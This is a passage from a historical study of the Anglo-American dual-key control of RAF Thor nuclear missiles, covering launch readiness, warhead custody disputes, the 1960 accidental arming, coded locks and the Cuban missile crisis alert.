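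The second hold left a nominal two minutes to launch, or just under three by the museum's averages, but it was much harder to sustain. Thor was designed to stay fuelled for only two hours. After that, the liquid oxygen began to freeze some of its parts, and the crew had to drain the missile and spend six hours getting it ready again. Americans at Vandenberg once kept a fuelled Thor on the pad for 24 hours, stopping because they feared for its structure, but this doesn't show that it could still have launched.

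To avoid losing the whole force after two hours, the RAF could hold only fifteen missiles at two minutes at any one time. Each missile could be held for two hours and then needed six to recover, so four groups of fifteen could take turns in an eight-hour cycle. But once the rotation was fully under way, fifteen missiles would be fuelled and the other forty-five would all be recovering. Constant evaporation was also expected to raise the demand for liquid oxygen seventyfold, and safety rules prohibited loading fuel into a fully armed missile.

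Six hours may also have been optimistic. Boyes gives the same figure for recovery after a practice countdown, when crews loaded only liquid oxygen. In a real alert they would also have loaded kerosene, which nobody in Britain could completely clean out of the missile. Boyes says the missile had to go back to Douglas in California for that. If leaders had held fuelled missiles for two hours and then decided against war, they might have had fewer usable Thors the next day.

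The table gives a rough estimate of how much time the holds could provide, calculated by subtracting the nominal launch time from the warning time for each kind of attack. British officials assumed in 1958 that radar might give forty minutes' warning of Soviet bombers. For a missile attack, Thor's own flight time gives a rough limit on the warning. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* puts that flight time at about 18 minutes, and a Soviet missile fired over a similar distance would have taken about as long. Using this figure generously assumes that radar detected the missile at the moment it was launched.

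| State of the Thor missile when the warning arrived | Minutes needed to launch | Minutes to decide, with 40 minutes' warning | Minutes to decide, with 18 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, at fifteen minutes' readiness | 15 | 25 | 3 |
| Upright, without fuel | 8 | 32 | 10 |
| Upright, with fuel | 2 | 38 | 16 |

The leaders would have had less time than this, because somebody had to assess the warning, connect the telephone call, and send and authenticate two sets of orders. In the 18-minute case, London and Washington would have had almost no time to talk if the missile was still lying in its shelter. The crews could have saved some time by starting the countdown while the leaders talked, but the leaders would still have had to agree before the final phases.

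A government could refuse a launch by sending no order, so the short countdown put much more pressure on agreeing than on refusing. But having only a few minutes could push a leader into agreeing too quickly, and a prime minister who asked for more time might have been told that the missiles would be destroyed on the ground.

Withdrawing a launch order would have been harder, because a leader would have had to get a second message down the same chain before the countdown ended. The last hold in either account of the sequence came at the end of phase 3, two or three minutes before launch. The American officer turned his key after that, so an American reversal would have had to reach the trailer in those same few minutes.

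Nobody could call the missile back once its engine had lifted it off the pad. On test flights in the United States, a safety officer could blow up a missile that went wrong, as happened 26 seconds into the only failed launch by an RAF training crew. The missiles in England had no destruct system.

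## Who held the warheads once they were on the missiles

An RAF crew could launch a Thor in fifteen minutes only if the warhead was already on it. The first plan for the deployment was to keep the warheads in central stores under American custody, like the bombs for RAF aircraft under Project E, and take them out to the missiles only if the international situation deteriorated. According to Twigge and Scott, planners estimated that the missiles would take 57 hours to become ready if the warheads came from Lakenheath, an American air base in Suffolk, and 24 hours if they came from stores at the four main Thor bases.

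Those hours protected the American veto, because anyone who wanted to use a warhead without permission would have had to take it from the store to a launch site and mount it on a missile, which gave Washington time to respond. Separate storage also matched an assurance the administration gave Congress in 1958, when it asked for the Atomic Energy Act to be loosened. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the assurance was that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile meant to carry them.

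### The briefing of May 1959

By spring 1959, the two air forces had to agree on what to tell their governments about the state of the missiles. Their officers met at the Pentagon on 12 May, and *Operational Status of THORS* (Swihart, 1959) records the discussion for the State Department.

The RAF had no warheads, not even dummies to practise with. Its officers accepted that the Americans would keep the real ones, but they could not plan a realistic rehearsal until somebody told them "who literally does what to what". They also lacked up-to-date manuals for firing the missiles, the latest American survey of the sites, and any overall record of what their own men had learned in training. When they asked how long a missile could stay pressurised and ready to launch, the Americans said they did not know yet. Both sides agreed that British crews could launch the missiles only with help from American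 personnel and the contractors.

Air Vice-Marshal Tuthill, who led the British party, nevertheless planned to recommend a joint statement that would give "an optimistic impression" of the force. Sandys wanted to tell the Commons something in July. Bomber Command declared its initial operational capability in June, which seems to overstate the force's readiness, given that conversation.

After the meeting, an American general named Wilson told Swihart that the British had not raised their real worry. He said their own regulations prohibited moving nuclear warheads by road, so strictly speaking the missiles could hardly ever be operational. According to another American general, the RAF was trying to keep this from the prime minister. This is hearsay, and the rule presumably had exceptions, since Britain's own bombs had to reach their airfields. But the rule would have caused the most trouble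 if the warheads were stored separately from the missiles. Warheads from Lakenheath would have had to travel more than a hundred miles to the Yorkshire squadrons, and even a store at a main base would have had to supply four other airfields. Permanently fitted warheads would also have needed transport, but in peacetime and without a deadline.

### Twenty-four hours' warning

The US senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, heard about the planned readiness times at a briefing in Britain. He was so dissatisfied that he threatened to raise the matter in Congress. The Air Ministry also wanted the warheads on the missiles, and argued in March 1960 that the "operational readiness of the weapons system" required it.

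British officials hesitated partly because they worried that a lightning strike on an armed missile might set off an explosion. A record of talks in August 1959 between Sir Richard Powell of the Ministry of Defence and Thomas Gates, the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the risk as "so remote as to justify disregarding it". Twigge and Scott write that the question still caused further delay.

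The Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised British ministers, expected only 24 hours of strategic warning before a heavy Soviet attack. Planners calculated that missiles with warheads from Lakenheath would be ready 33 hours after the attack began. Missiles with warheads from the main bases would be ready just as the attack arrived, if both governments ordered the warheads moved as soon as they received the warning. In January 1960 the Secretary of State for Air wrote to the Minister of Defence on the subject, and the conclusion was that Thor would be "largely valueless" unless its warheads were already fitted.

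Separate storage would also have forced ministers in a crisis to decide when to send convoys of nuclear warheads across eastern England to make Thor usable. The public and perhaps Soviet agents could have seen the convoys, so ministers trying to calm the crisis would have had good reason to wait, and any delay would have used up part of the 24 hours. Until the convoys arrived, the Soviet Union could have disabled the whole force by destroying a few stores.

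Twigge and Scott say the decision to fit the warheads to the missiles came in May 1960. On 25 July a Bomber Command directive required the force to be able to "react within tactical warning at all times", meaning after the first sign that an attack was on its way. The first readiness plan, issued the same month, could not have worked with the warheads in storage.

The Department of Defense gives different dates, with the warheads reaching England in October 1958 and going onto the missiles in 1959. The first date may be right, since the warheads could have been at Lakenheath without the RAF having any. The second seems unlikely for the whole force, because British ministers were still comparing storage sites in November 1959 and the Air Ministry was still arguing for fitted warheads in March 1960. In September 1960 the Pentagon wrote to Congress about what a later State Department paper calls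 "a significant change in procedures at the Thor sites". If any warheads went onto missiles in 1959, it was probably for a trial or on only a few missiles.

### Can one key amount to custody?

The other reason for hesitating was legal. On 16 May 1960 Anderson wrote to Christian Herter, by then Secretary of State, objecting that fitting the warheads would make American custody meaningless. Twigge and Scott identify the writer only by that surname, but he was almost certainly Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised nuclear weapons.

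The letter described a warhead attached to a missile that another country operated, where "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". It argued that if holding one key counted as exclusive American custody, the ally could also claim exclusive custody, because it had a key too.

Two governments cannot both have exclusive custody of the same warhead, so the fact that each held a necessary key shows that each had a veto, not that either had custody. One key was for the warhead and the other for the rocket, but this division gave each government control of its own part of the weapon only in the sense that each could stop a launch or an explosion. It does not settle who was keeping the warhead, which now sat on a British missile at an RAF station, with RAF technicians working around it.

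The answer also depends on whether "held" means possession or custody. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited any other government from possessing an American atomic weapon. According to the Department of Defense, the act did not contain the word "custody", and the term seems to have come in with an offer that Secretary of State Dulles made to NATO in December 1957. NATO's military headquarters then defined custody as enough American control over access that nobody could get a weapon, or information about one, without authority except by force, but it did not specify how much force.

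A guarded store easily meets that definition, but it is less clear that a launch site does. An RAF crew would probably have needed force to take the American officer's key, but technicians might have reached the warhead without force. It would have been even harder to claim that Washington alone had "possession" of the warheads, which may be why the committee objected to the change of word.

Anderson's complaint probably did not surprise Herter, who had already supported a looser arrangement for another weapon. In June 1959 the Department of Defense (1959) proposed arming RAF fighters with Genie, an American nuclear rocket for use against aircraft. American personnel would watch over the loaded fighters until they were ordered into the air. A pilot might have to fire before the president could formally transfer the weapon, so the department suggested a new concept, "control without physical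 custody". A senior American commander would still have to confirm that the target was hostile. That October Herter (1959) and the Secretary of Defense jointly recommended the plan to Eisenhower.

The United States kept more control over Thor than over Genie, because a Genie would have flown away from its American guards, whereas Thor's authentication officer stayed beside the launch console with his key. This is the best argument for the decision of May 1960. With the warheads in storage, the sixty missiles could not have been ready in time, and they would have given the Soviet Union targets without doing much to deter it. Even with the warheads fitted, the president could refuse a launch by sending no order.

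The decision weakened American custody, though. With separate storage, a failure of the key system would not have mattered until somebody had also spent hours moving and mounting a warhead. Once the warheads were on the missiles, American control depended on one officer and the equipment his key operated. In the words of the Department of Defense's history, custody "hung by the thin thread" of a single key. The United States still owned the warheads and had a veto, but it no longer had custody in the sense Congress had understood in 1958.

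### What Congress found

The Joint Committee had been uneasy for months before Anderson's letter. In a closed session on 2 February 1960, it questioned officials about custody. A New York newspaper had the story by the next morning, and Eisenhower discussed sharing weapons with allies at a press conference. That afternoon Anderson publicly reminded the administration that its witnesses had told the committee, "time after time", that the 1958 law did not allow complete weapons to leave American custody. To change that, the president would have to ask Congress to amend the law.

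James Ramey, who worked for the committee, set out its grievance more fully that year in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He wrote that nobody officially told the committee about the two-key system for Thor and Jupiter until it asked. The Pentagon kept the system classified as secret even after newspaper correspondents had toured a Thor base in England and published photographs of it. Ramey thought the United States had at most joint custody of a warhead fitted to a foreign missile. He accepted that the arrangement might have good operational reasons, but argued that the administration should have disclosed and discussed it before acting.

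In November and December 1960, a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield visited fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to an appraisal by the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961). The office was critical of the subcommittee, remarking that its members had found what many of them hoped to find.

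The subcommittee concluded in its report, which the Department of Defense's history quotes at length, that the State and Defense departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It was more cautious about whether anyone had broken the law, expressing "serious doubt" that the American role with weapons on alert, on both aircraft and missiles, satisfied the ban on foreign possession. It said unequivocally that the alert procedures contradicted the assurances of 1958.

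Holifield's group wanted the administration to choose openly, and did not insist that the warheads go back into storage. If the United States meant to share possession or control of its weapons with allies, the group held, it should propose a change in the law and defend it at hearings. The group also wanted the basic rules on custody to appear in agreements between governments, which Congress could review, rather than in technical arrangements between military services. This applied directly to Thor, because the two air forces had settled the routes for the launch orders in a technical agreement. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later recalled, in a session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, that the inspection had led it to recommend electronic devices. These were the beginning of the coded locks later fitted to American weapons abroad.

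The administration did not much want to settle the legal question. In December 1960 a State Department official told the committee that a law allowing "joint possession" would be undesirable because it would limit American freedom of action. Vague wording suited an administration that wanted to deploy missiles quickly, keep its allies loyal and avoid a fight in Congress. It also let officials avoid deciding how much control the United States could give up and still have custody of the warheads.

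The State Department did not know exactly what custody involved. Its paper of 28 February 1961 says that American diplomats had assured the Soviet Union that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons it stocked for NATO forces. The department asked the Pentagon how that custody worked only after this assurance had been given. In the summer of 1960 it tried to send one of its officials, John Hillar, to look at typical storage sites. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, objected, and the department gave way, according to its *John Hillar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960). Hillar got only as far as Paris. The Pentagon did not send the technical agreements until 30 January 1961, and within three weeks it suggested that custody overseas was a matter for its own commanders.

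In their paper, the diplomats concluded that once anyone accepted that a warhead could sit on an ally's missile, it was "virtually impossible" to judge a particular arrangement without seeing the set-up. The security of a fitted warhead was harder to describe on paper than that of a locked store, because it depended on details such as the wiring, the position of the key switch and who could walk up to the missile. The diplomats recommended that civilian officials visit sites periodically, and warned that the military would keep pressing for refinements to improve readiness.

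The Thor warheads stayed on their missiles, although the new president took the inspection seriously. On 23 February 1961 Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he was reading Holifield's report and wanted to be sure they all read it. According to the Department of the Navy's *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961), he asked whether American control of the weapons "actually conformed to law" and whether he should change the procedures.

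### The Valiants at Marham

The same pressure for readiness weakened the Project E rule that American bombs stayed under guard until the president released them. In January 1960 Norstad decided to keep part of NATO's nuclear strike force on constant alert with complete weapons already loaded, including on allies' aircraft. The procedure took effect that July, and the Joint Committee complained that it had not been told promptly.

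Normally, each V-bomber squadron kept one aircraft on alert. Scott writes in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that during the crisis, in October 1962, 24 Valiant bombers assigned to the NATO commander were loaded with American Mark V bombs at Marham, in Norfolk, in conflict with the American custody requirements.

It is unclear who authorised the loading. The American custodians at Marham held the bombs, so they must have helped or at least stood aside. Washington may not have known how many aircraft were loaded. Twigge and Scott found that the Joint Chiefs, in a message on 25 October, notified Kennedy of the alert state of only three of the Valiants assigned to NATO. The others may have been loaded later, or the White House may have learned about them another way.

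Custody was weaker at Marham than at the Thor sites, where an American officer held a key. Marham's Valiant bombers had all-British crews, so once a loaded bomber had taken off, no American was on board to stop it.

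## Could either side have launched alone?

Launching a Thor required one American to turn a key and a full RAF crew, whereas a loaded Valiant at Marham could have taken off without American help. The effect of either government's refusal depended on what the other side could still have done at the launch site.

### One American and a safe

From the summer of 1960, an RAF crew had almost everything it needed for a nuclear launch. The missile and the station were British, RAF police guarded them, and the warhead was already in place. The crew lacked only what the American key did, which was to arm the warhead and probably also to let the countdown finish. With one American authentication officer on duty at each site, about twenty men at any time held the veto over sixty missiles.

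Other Americans worked with the squadrons. The Federation of American Scientists lists four tasks for the detachment that SAC assigned to a Thor squadron: keeping and maintaining the warheads, handling American release orders, running the US Air Force's communications, and training the RAF. The people who maintained the warheads could presumably have removed or disabled them if Washington had begun to distrust London and had a few hours to act, but they could have done little about a crew that tried to launch without warning.

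The safe protected the American authentication officer's key from theft, but not from someone prepared to threaten him. He worked among RAF colleagues, and former officers disagree about whether the Americans carried weapons even during the Cuban missile crisis. He could have called his command post, but a warning would not have stopped a missile minutes from launch.

No further safeguard backed up the officer's key. As Twigge and Scott note, the United States never fitted Thor with permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. The president's message authorized the officer to turn his key, but the equipment worked without the message. The key would therefore also have worked if someone had forced him to turn it or had turned it in his place.

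### The arming accident of 1960

In 1960 an RAF launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Twigge and Scott got the story from a letter by a former RAF officer, Squadron Leader Colin Burch, and cite no report from the time. According to their account, Douglas and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in all the missiles as soon as they heard of it, while both governments played the incident down.

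The historians do not explain what was wrong with the switch or say in which month the accident happened. The decision to fit the warheads came only in May 1960, so the missile may not have been carrying a real one. Even with a warhead fitted, the accident would not have caused an explosion on the ground, because the final arming signal came only in flight.

The accident removed the American veto over that missile. Until somebody noticed and reset the switch, the British could apparently have carried out a nuclear launch with their key alone. The accident also showed that the switch could move to its armed position without the American key, so a crew that knew about the fault would not have needed to open the safe or overpower anybody. The decision to modify every missile suggests the engineers thought they all had the same weakness.

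According to a British record of the Minister of Defence's visit to the United States, dated 19 September 1962, "at one time it had been possible for many American missiles" to launch simultaneously through a particular combination of accidents. The record is better evidence than a letter written long afterwards because it comes from an official file of the period. But the quoted words do not mention Thor and could refer to missiles in the United States.

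An accidental launch from standby seems very unlikely, because a fault would have had to start the countdown, raise the missile and fuel it. Because the sequence was automatic, this is a little less far-fetched, but the crew would have had most of fifteen minutes to notice. An accident during a hold, with the missile already upright and fuelled, is easier to imagine. If the admission did cover Thor, the British veto had been faulty too, and ministers heard about it only after the danger had passed. Twigge and Scott conclude that the problems with accidental launch "appear to have been eliminated" by October 1962.

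### "A game we all played"

George Stalker, the former launch control officer who described the countdown to Twigge and Scott, told them that devising ways around dual control was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott took the purpose to be "constructive rather than sinister". That seems plausible, since crews who spent long shifts on isolated airfields beside the same equipment were well placed to find its faults, and engineers could repair any they reported, as they did after the 1960 accident.

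Stalker's remark is one man's recollection, and "we all" may be an exaggeration. In the words the historians quote, he does not say that anybody found a method that worked or tried one on a missile. No source suggests that any crew intended a launch. But the remark shows that at least some of the men the American key was meant to restrain had thought about how to get past it. Twigge and Scott think somebody might have found a way past dual control, "certainly in the early stages", and they do not entirely rule out that an RAF crew could have armed a Thor in a crisis.

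A disturbed or reckless launch control officer would also have had difficulty persuading his own crew to launch without orders. The console operator beside him and the technicians around the missile would have expected a valid British order before a real launch. The American veto therefore depended heavily on RAF discipline, which the Americans did not control.

That protection would have disappeared if a prime minister had ordered a launch after the president had refused. The RAF would have had to get past the American officers at twenty sites at nearly the same time, since an alarm from one would have alerted the rest. This would have taken secret preparation, but probably not much force. Once the countdowns were running, Washington could not have intervened at the sites and would have had to rely on its officers there to hold out or damage the equipment.

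Britain had good reasons not to try to launch the Thors alone. The RAF also had bombers with British bombs, which Britain could use without American agreement. Without coded locks on those weapons, Twigge and Scott observe, the head of Bomber Command had de facto control over Britain's strategic nuclear arsenal. The bombers were therefore an easier way to attack the Soviet Union against American wishes. Seizing the Thors would have added sixty large warheads to the attack, but it would have meant assaulting American officers just when Britain most needed American help against Soviet retaliation.

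The prospect of offending the United States would have strongly discouraged Britain from launching alone in peacetime and through most crises. It would have mattered much less if Soviet missiles were already on their way and the president could not be reached or would not act, because a government that expected to be destroyed within minutes had little left to lose. British ministers wanted a deterrent of their own for that situation. The American veto was therefore weakest in the case where the two governments were most likely to disagree.

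### What it would have taken to override the British

The United States owned the warhead and held one key. To launch a Thor without Britain, it would also have needed the British key, people who could run the countdown, and control of an RAF station for at least 15 minutes. Because only one American took part in the launch procedure, Twigge and Scott call it "virtually inconceivable" that the United States could have overridden the British veto.

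Their argument is weaker for the first year or two of the deployment, when Americans knew more about launching Thor than the British did. A SAC crew had fired one from Vandenberg on 16 December 1958, according to *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 4*, part of a history of an American missile-testing unit. In May 1959 British crews still needed American help to launch. Some Americans could therefore have done the work of an RAF crew, and some of them were presumably in England.

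But at that stage the plan was still to keep the warheads in storage. To launch on their own, the Americans would have had to bring one onto an RAF station and mount it on a British missile in full view of the British, who had not consented. By the time the warheads were permanently in place, the Americans were withdrawing from launch operations, and from mid-1961, according to the same history, only RAF personnel carried them out. The United States therefore had much less spare launch skill once the warheads were on the missiles than it had before.

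Coercing the crew would also have been difficult. Taking a key or pressing on a faulty switch needs only a moment, but a countdown lasted fifteen minutes, and an American with a pistol would have had to watch the launch control officer, the console operator and anyone near the missile throughout. Any of them might have spoiled the launch with a deliberate mistake, and RAF police were outside the trailer.

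The separate British order would have made it hard for the Americans to launch by deception. The American authentication officer could have told the British crew that the prime minister had agreed, but the crew were supposed to wait for their own coded message through Bomber Command. To deceive them, somebody would have had to forge that message or mislead a British headquarters. Pressing the prime minister to agree would have been much simpler, and no arrangement of keys could have prevented it.

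A missile at fifteen minutes' readiness already had its target data, and turning the British key started a largely automatic launch sequence. Several armed Americans who knew the console might therefore conceivably have seized one trailer, taken the key from the launch control officer's neck and launched one missile before the station could react. Whether this could have succeeded is uncertain, because it is unclear how much work the RAF technicians still had to do by hand during a countdown.

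"Virtually inconceivable" may be slightly too strong for a single missile, but it seems right for the whole force. To use all sixty Thors, the United States would have had to occupy twenty British airfields with trained crews and overcome about four thousand RAF officers and men before any of them disabled a missile. It would have gained little, since SAC had other weapons for the same targets.

| | American veto | British veto |
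|---|---|---|
| What the other side already held | Missile, crew, site and, from 1960, a fitted warhead | Warhead and one key |
| What the other side lacked | The effect of the American key | The British key, a launch crew and control of the site |
| Who stood in the way | One American officer | An RAF crew, with the rest of the station behind it |
| Reported failure | Accidental arming in 1960 | None specific to Thor |
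| Main cost of overriding it | Loss of the American alliance | An attack on an ally's bases |

The side that operates a system has the stronger veto, because its people can stop work at any point and the other side cannot easily replace them. The American officer could withhold only one action. If someone else could perform that action, or the missile could be launched without it, the United States had to rely on Britain's unwillingness to betray an ally.

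### Why Washington wanted a coded lock

The idea of replacing some of that trust with a code came from the congressional inspection of nuclear bases in late 1960. Two scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, were advising the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Representative Chet Holifield later told General Lemnitzer that Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, in case somebody seized the weapons or a host country had a "Colonel's Revolt". Holifield called the existing arrangement "just a token custody", according to a September 1962 transcript at the National Security Archive. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, had travelled with the inspectors, and the commission's laboratories soon began work on the device.

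Holifield worried about some allies much more than others. The committee was thinking of countries whose governments might fall, or where Communists had influence, and it seems to have regarded Britain as the most dependable host. Turkey and Italy had Jupiter missiles under a two-key system like Thor's. Twigge and Scott note that President Kennedy worried greatly at the height of the Cuban crisis that someone might use the Turkish Jupiters without authority.

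Kennedy had taken the problem seriously well before then. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks, as the National Security Archive recounts. On 6 June 1962 he decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the order, and in an attached memorandum his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained what the locks could do.

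Wiesner listed four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty. A lock might:

- stop a single psychotic individual;
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat;
- keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Existing safeguards met the first aim at least partly. No lock then available could fully meet the last aim, because people who had captured a weapon might bypass the lock given enough time. Wiesner wrote that to prevent this, the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter troops from using the weapons on their own initiative.

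### How the locks worked

The Atomic Energy Commission proposed an electromechanical lock for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. The weapon would not operate until the lock received a preset number. An early version, on the Pershing missile, used a four-digit number, which allows ten thousand combinations, far too many to try during a countdown.

Some bombs could not easily be fitted with this lock. For those, the commission proposed putting a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a removable part the bomb needed to work. For short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells, it proposed keeping the plugs in safes that would destroy their contents if anyone tampered with the safes. It did not yet have a solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that presented "a particularly difficult problem" because it was so small, and perhaps because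 it would be so close to the front line.

The control a lock provided depended on who had the number that opened it. If a headquarters kept the number and sent it only with the order to fire, neither the host country's troops nor the American guard could arm the weapon beforehand. The headquarters could also give the number to the guard, which Wiesner's memorandum presented as a useful option in an emergency. The weapon would then be exactly as ready, and under as much control, as it had been without the lock.

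Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's commander, worried about the first arrangement. He told the committee in September 1962 that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that American forces might find their weapons useless because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said, by a device the government had introduced too hastily. Wiesner had argued that any system of control already needed a way to send the order to fire, and that the code could travel by the same route. This is a good answer as long as the route works. If it fails, a guard without the code cannot act on his own judgement, which is the purpose of the lock and also its main military drawback.

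The committee agreed with Lemnitzer that weapons entirely in American hands did not need the locks. According to Holifield, Kennedy's advisers were concerned about treating one ally differently from another. Locking American weapons too may have made the policy less insulting to the allies, though this reason does not appear in the June order, which required the Secretary of Defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of installing the locks on weapons for both American and allied forces.

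### What a code would have changed for Thor

Thor would probably not have received the locks even if it had stayed longer. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, but Thor's American orders came through SAC. Wiesner's memorandum discussed whether to include weapons based in Britain but committed to NATO, and named the Jupiters as obvious candidates without mentioning Thor. The programme also came too late for Thor. Wiesner estimated that the version Kennedy chose would take until August 1964. It received the highest national priority in March 1963 (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963), after the first Thor squadrons had disbanded.

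If the warhead had been fitted with a combination lock in 1960, and the combination had been kept at an American headquarters, forcing the keyway would not have armed the warhead. Threatening the authentication officer would not have helped either, because he would not have known the combination. A British government that wanted to use the missiles alone would have needed technicians to bypass the lock long before launch. They might have managed it in days or weeks, but they could hardly have done it in the forty minutes between a radar warning and the arrival of Soviet bombers.

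With a coded lock, the American veto would have depended much less on one man in a trailer and on how desperate London was. It would still have covered only the warhead. If the key did not also block the countdown, which remains uncertain, a British crew could still have launched an unarmed missile. The British veto would not have changed, because knowing the code would not have helped the Americans raise or fuel a missile.

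Requiring a code would have added another way for an agreed launch to fail. Even if both governments had agreed and sent their orders, the missile would have been useless unless the code reached the site within the few minutes available. Britain later decided that, for its own deterrent, this kind of risk was worse than the risk of unauthorised use. Its Trident submarines have no permissive action links, physical or electronic, because, as Gower explains, a captain must be able to carry out the prime minister's last instructions after an attack has destroyed the government that could have sent a code.

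## What happened in the Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Over the next twelve days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time, while sixty Thors stood in eastern England with their warheads fitted. The crisis was the only serious test of the dual-key arrangement, and only a partial one. Neither Britain nor the United States ordered a launch, so nobody found out whether an officer would have refused to turn his key, or whether both governments' orders would have reached twenty sites in time. The British and American governments did have to decide how ready the missiles should be, and the British government learned how much influence it had over American decisions that could have led to war.

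### The American alert and the British one

The Americans acted first. On 22 October, the day Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed SAC to keep some bombers in the air and disperse others to civilian airports. At 23:00 GMT, according to Richards's *Time Is No Longer Our Ally*, the US Air Force's commands went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five American levels of readiness. On 24 October, SAC went to DEFCON 2, the level just below war. Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* records that this move was widely publicised.

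The US government also wanted a NATO alert. Macmillan, still prime minister, wrote in his diary that the Americans were urging this "in a rather panicky way". An alert would have required Britain to issue a royal proclamation and call up reservists. Over dinner on 22 October, Macmillan told General Norstad, the NATO commander, that Britain would not agree at this stage, because mobilisation had sometimes caused war and the extra forces would have no military significance. Norstad shared his view and reported the next day that he had persuaded the US government to be more reasonable.

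Bomber Command therefore stayed officially at Alert Condition 4, its normal peacetime state, for most of the week. On the evening of Friday 26 October, its senior officers attended the command's annual ball. Woolven cautions against taking this as a sign that all was normal, because the ball brought them together at headquarters and cancelling it would have attracted attention.

At 11:00 the next morning Macmillan met the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Thomas Pike. Pike reported afterwards that the prime minister insisted there be no overt preparations. Macmillan did not want Bomber Command "to be alerted", but he wanted it ready to take the appropriate steps if necessary. Pike then told Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, to be on the alert and to keep his key personnel on their stations. At 13:00 Cross declared Alert Condition 3, a "precautionary alert", which lasted until 09:09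 on 5 November.

| Period | Strategic Air Command | Bomber Command |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 October | DEFCON 3 | Alert Condition 4 (normal) |
| 24–27 October | DEFCON 2 | Alert Condition 4 (normal) |
| 27 October–5 November | DEFCON 2 | Alert Condition 3 (precautionary) |
| 5–20 November | DEFCON 2 | Alert Condition 4 (normal) |

The difference in alert status strained the dual-key arrangement. The authentication officers at the Thor sites belonged to SAC, so they were presumably one step from a war footing while the RAF officers beside them were officially still at peace. An American launch order on 25 October would have reached a British crew that its own headquarters had not put on alert.

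Such an order could not have launched a missile without its British counterpart, so the mismatch did not weaken the British veto. The mismatch did make an agreed launch less certain, because the plan relied on both officers being ready within the same few minutes. Twigge and Scott report no quarrel between British and American officers at any site. The missiles were also readier than their official alert state implied, since most stood at fifteen minutes' readiness even in peacetime.

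### Fifty-nine missiles by telephone

On 27 October Cross brought 59 of the 60 Thors to fifteen minutes' readiness. The sixtieth was probably the one the RAF had taken out of the front line in 1961 for its training school at Feltwell. In November Cross told his commanders that he had needed only the telephone to do this, and that nothing had visibly changed. A Thor at fifteen minutes' readiness still lay in its shelter, so he could prepare the missiles much more discreetly than the bombers. The crews had also practised in an exercise that September, when 59 missiles were available for launch five and a half hours after the alert.

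Sources differ on how big a change this was. Twigge and Scott put the normal number of missiles on standby at 39, or 65 per cent of the force. An Air Staff paper of December 1961, quoted by Richards, gives an average of 45 to 50 at fifteen minutes' readiness. Cross gave the normal figure as 54 in a letter of 30 November 1962. He may therefore have added anywhere from five to twenty missiles.

The first two figures are compatible, because the readiness plan of October 1961 set 65 per cent as a minimum and the RAF could have kept more missiles ready. But Twigge and Scott describe the 39 missiles as about thirty minutes from launch, which is hard to reconcile with that plan. Cross's figure is the closest in time to the crisis, but he was warning the Air Ministry how many ready weapons it would lose with Thor, so a high number helped his case. On any of these figures, most of the force was ready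 before he telephoned.

Cross apparently did not consult the Americans, and the arrangement did not require him to. The 1958 agreement required a joint decision to launch, but the RAF could bring a missile to fifteen minutes' readiness without either officer turning a key. The American veto covered only the last few minutes before a launch and gave Washington no say over how ready the RAF made the missiles before then.

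The Americans in Britain must have known, however. Ian Madelin, a former head of the RAF's Air Historical Branch who had interviewed Cross, wrote that "he could not do this without 7th Air Division knowing", and that Cross knew the division was talking to SAC. Cross had returned from a ten-day tour of SAC's American bases on 14 October, but he recalled that once the crisis began, nobody at SAC's headquarters answered the telephone until it was over. He suspected that this was deliberate. He said much the same about the Air Ministry, but Pike did reach him on 27 October, so his memory cannot be entirely accurate.

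It is less clear whether the news reached Washington. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who studied nuclear weapons accidents, found no sign in the available records that senior officials there knew Britain was putting its nuclear forces on higher alert. Twigge and Scott add that Kennedy received notice of the alert state of the Jupiters and of seven British aircraft assigned to NATO, but not of the Thors. SAC may not have reported the Thors' alert state because fifteen minutes' readiness was normal for them. A report may also have gone up the chain of command but not survived in the files.

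If Washington did not know, the gap was serious, because American leaders were treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of whether Moscow meant to fire them. On 26 October the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told the British ambassador that "a very serious situation" would arise if any of them moved into a firing position. The next day Cross readied 59 Thors, which carried American warheads and could reach the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could likewise have taken this as a sign of intent to fire, although Scott writes that very little is known about what Soviet intelligence noticed or how Moscow understood the dual-key system.

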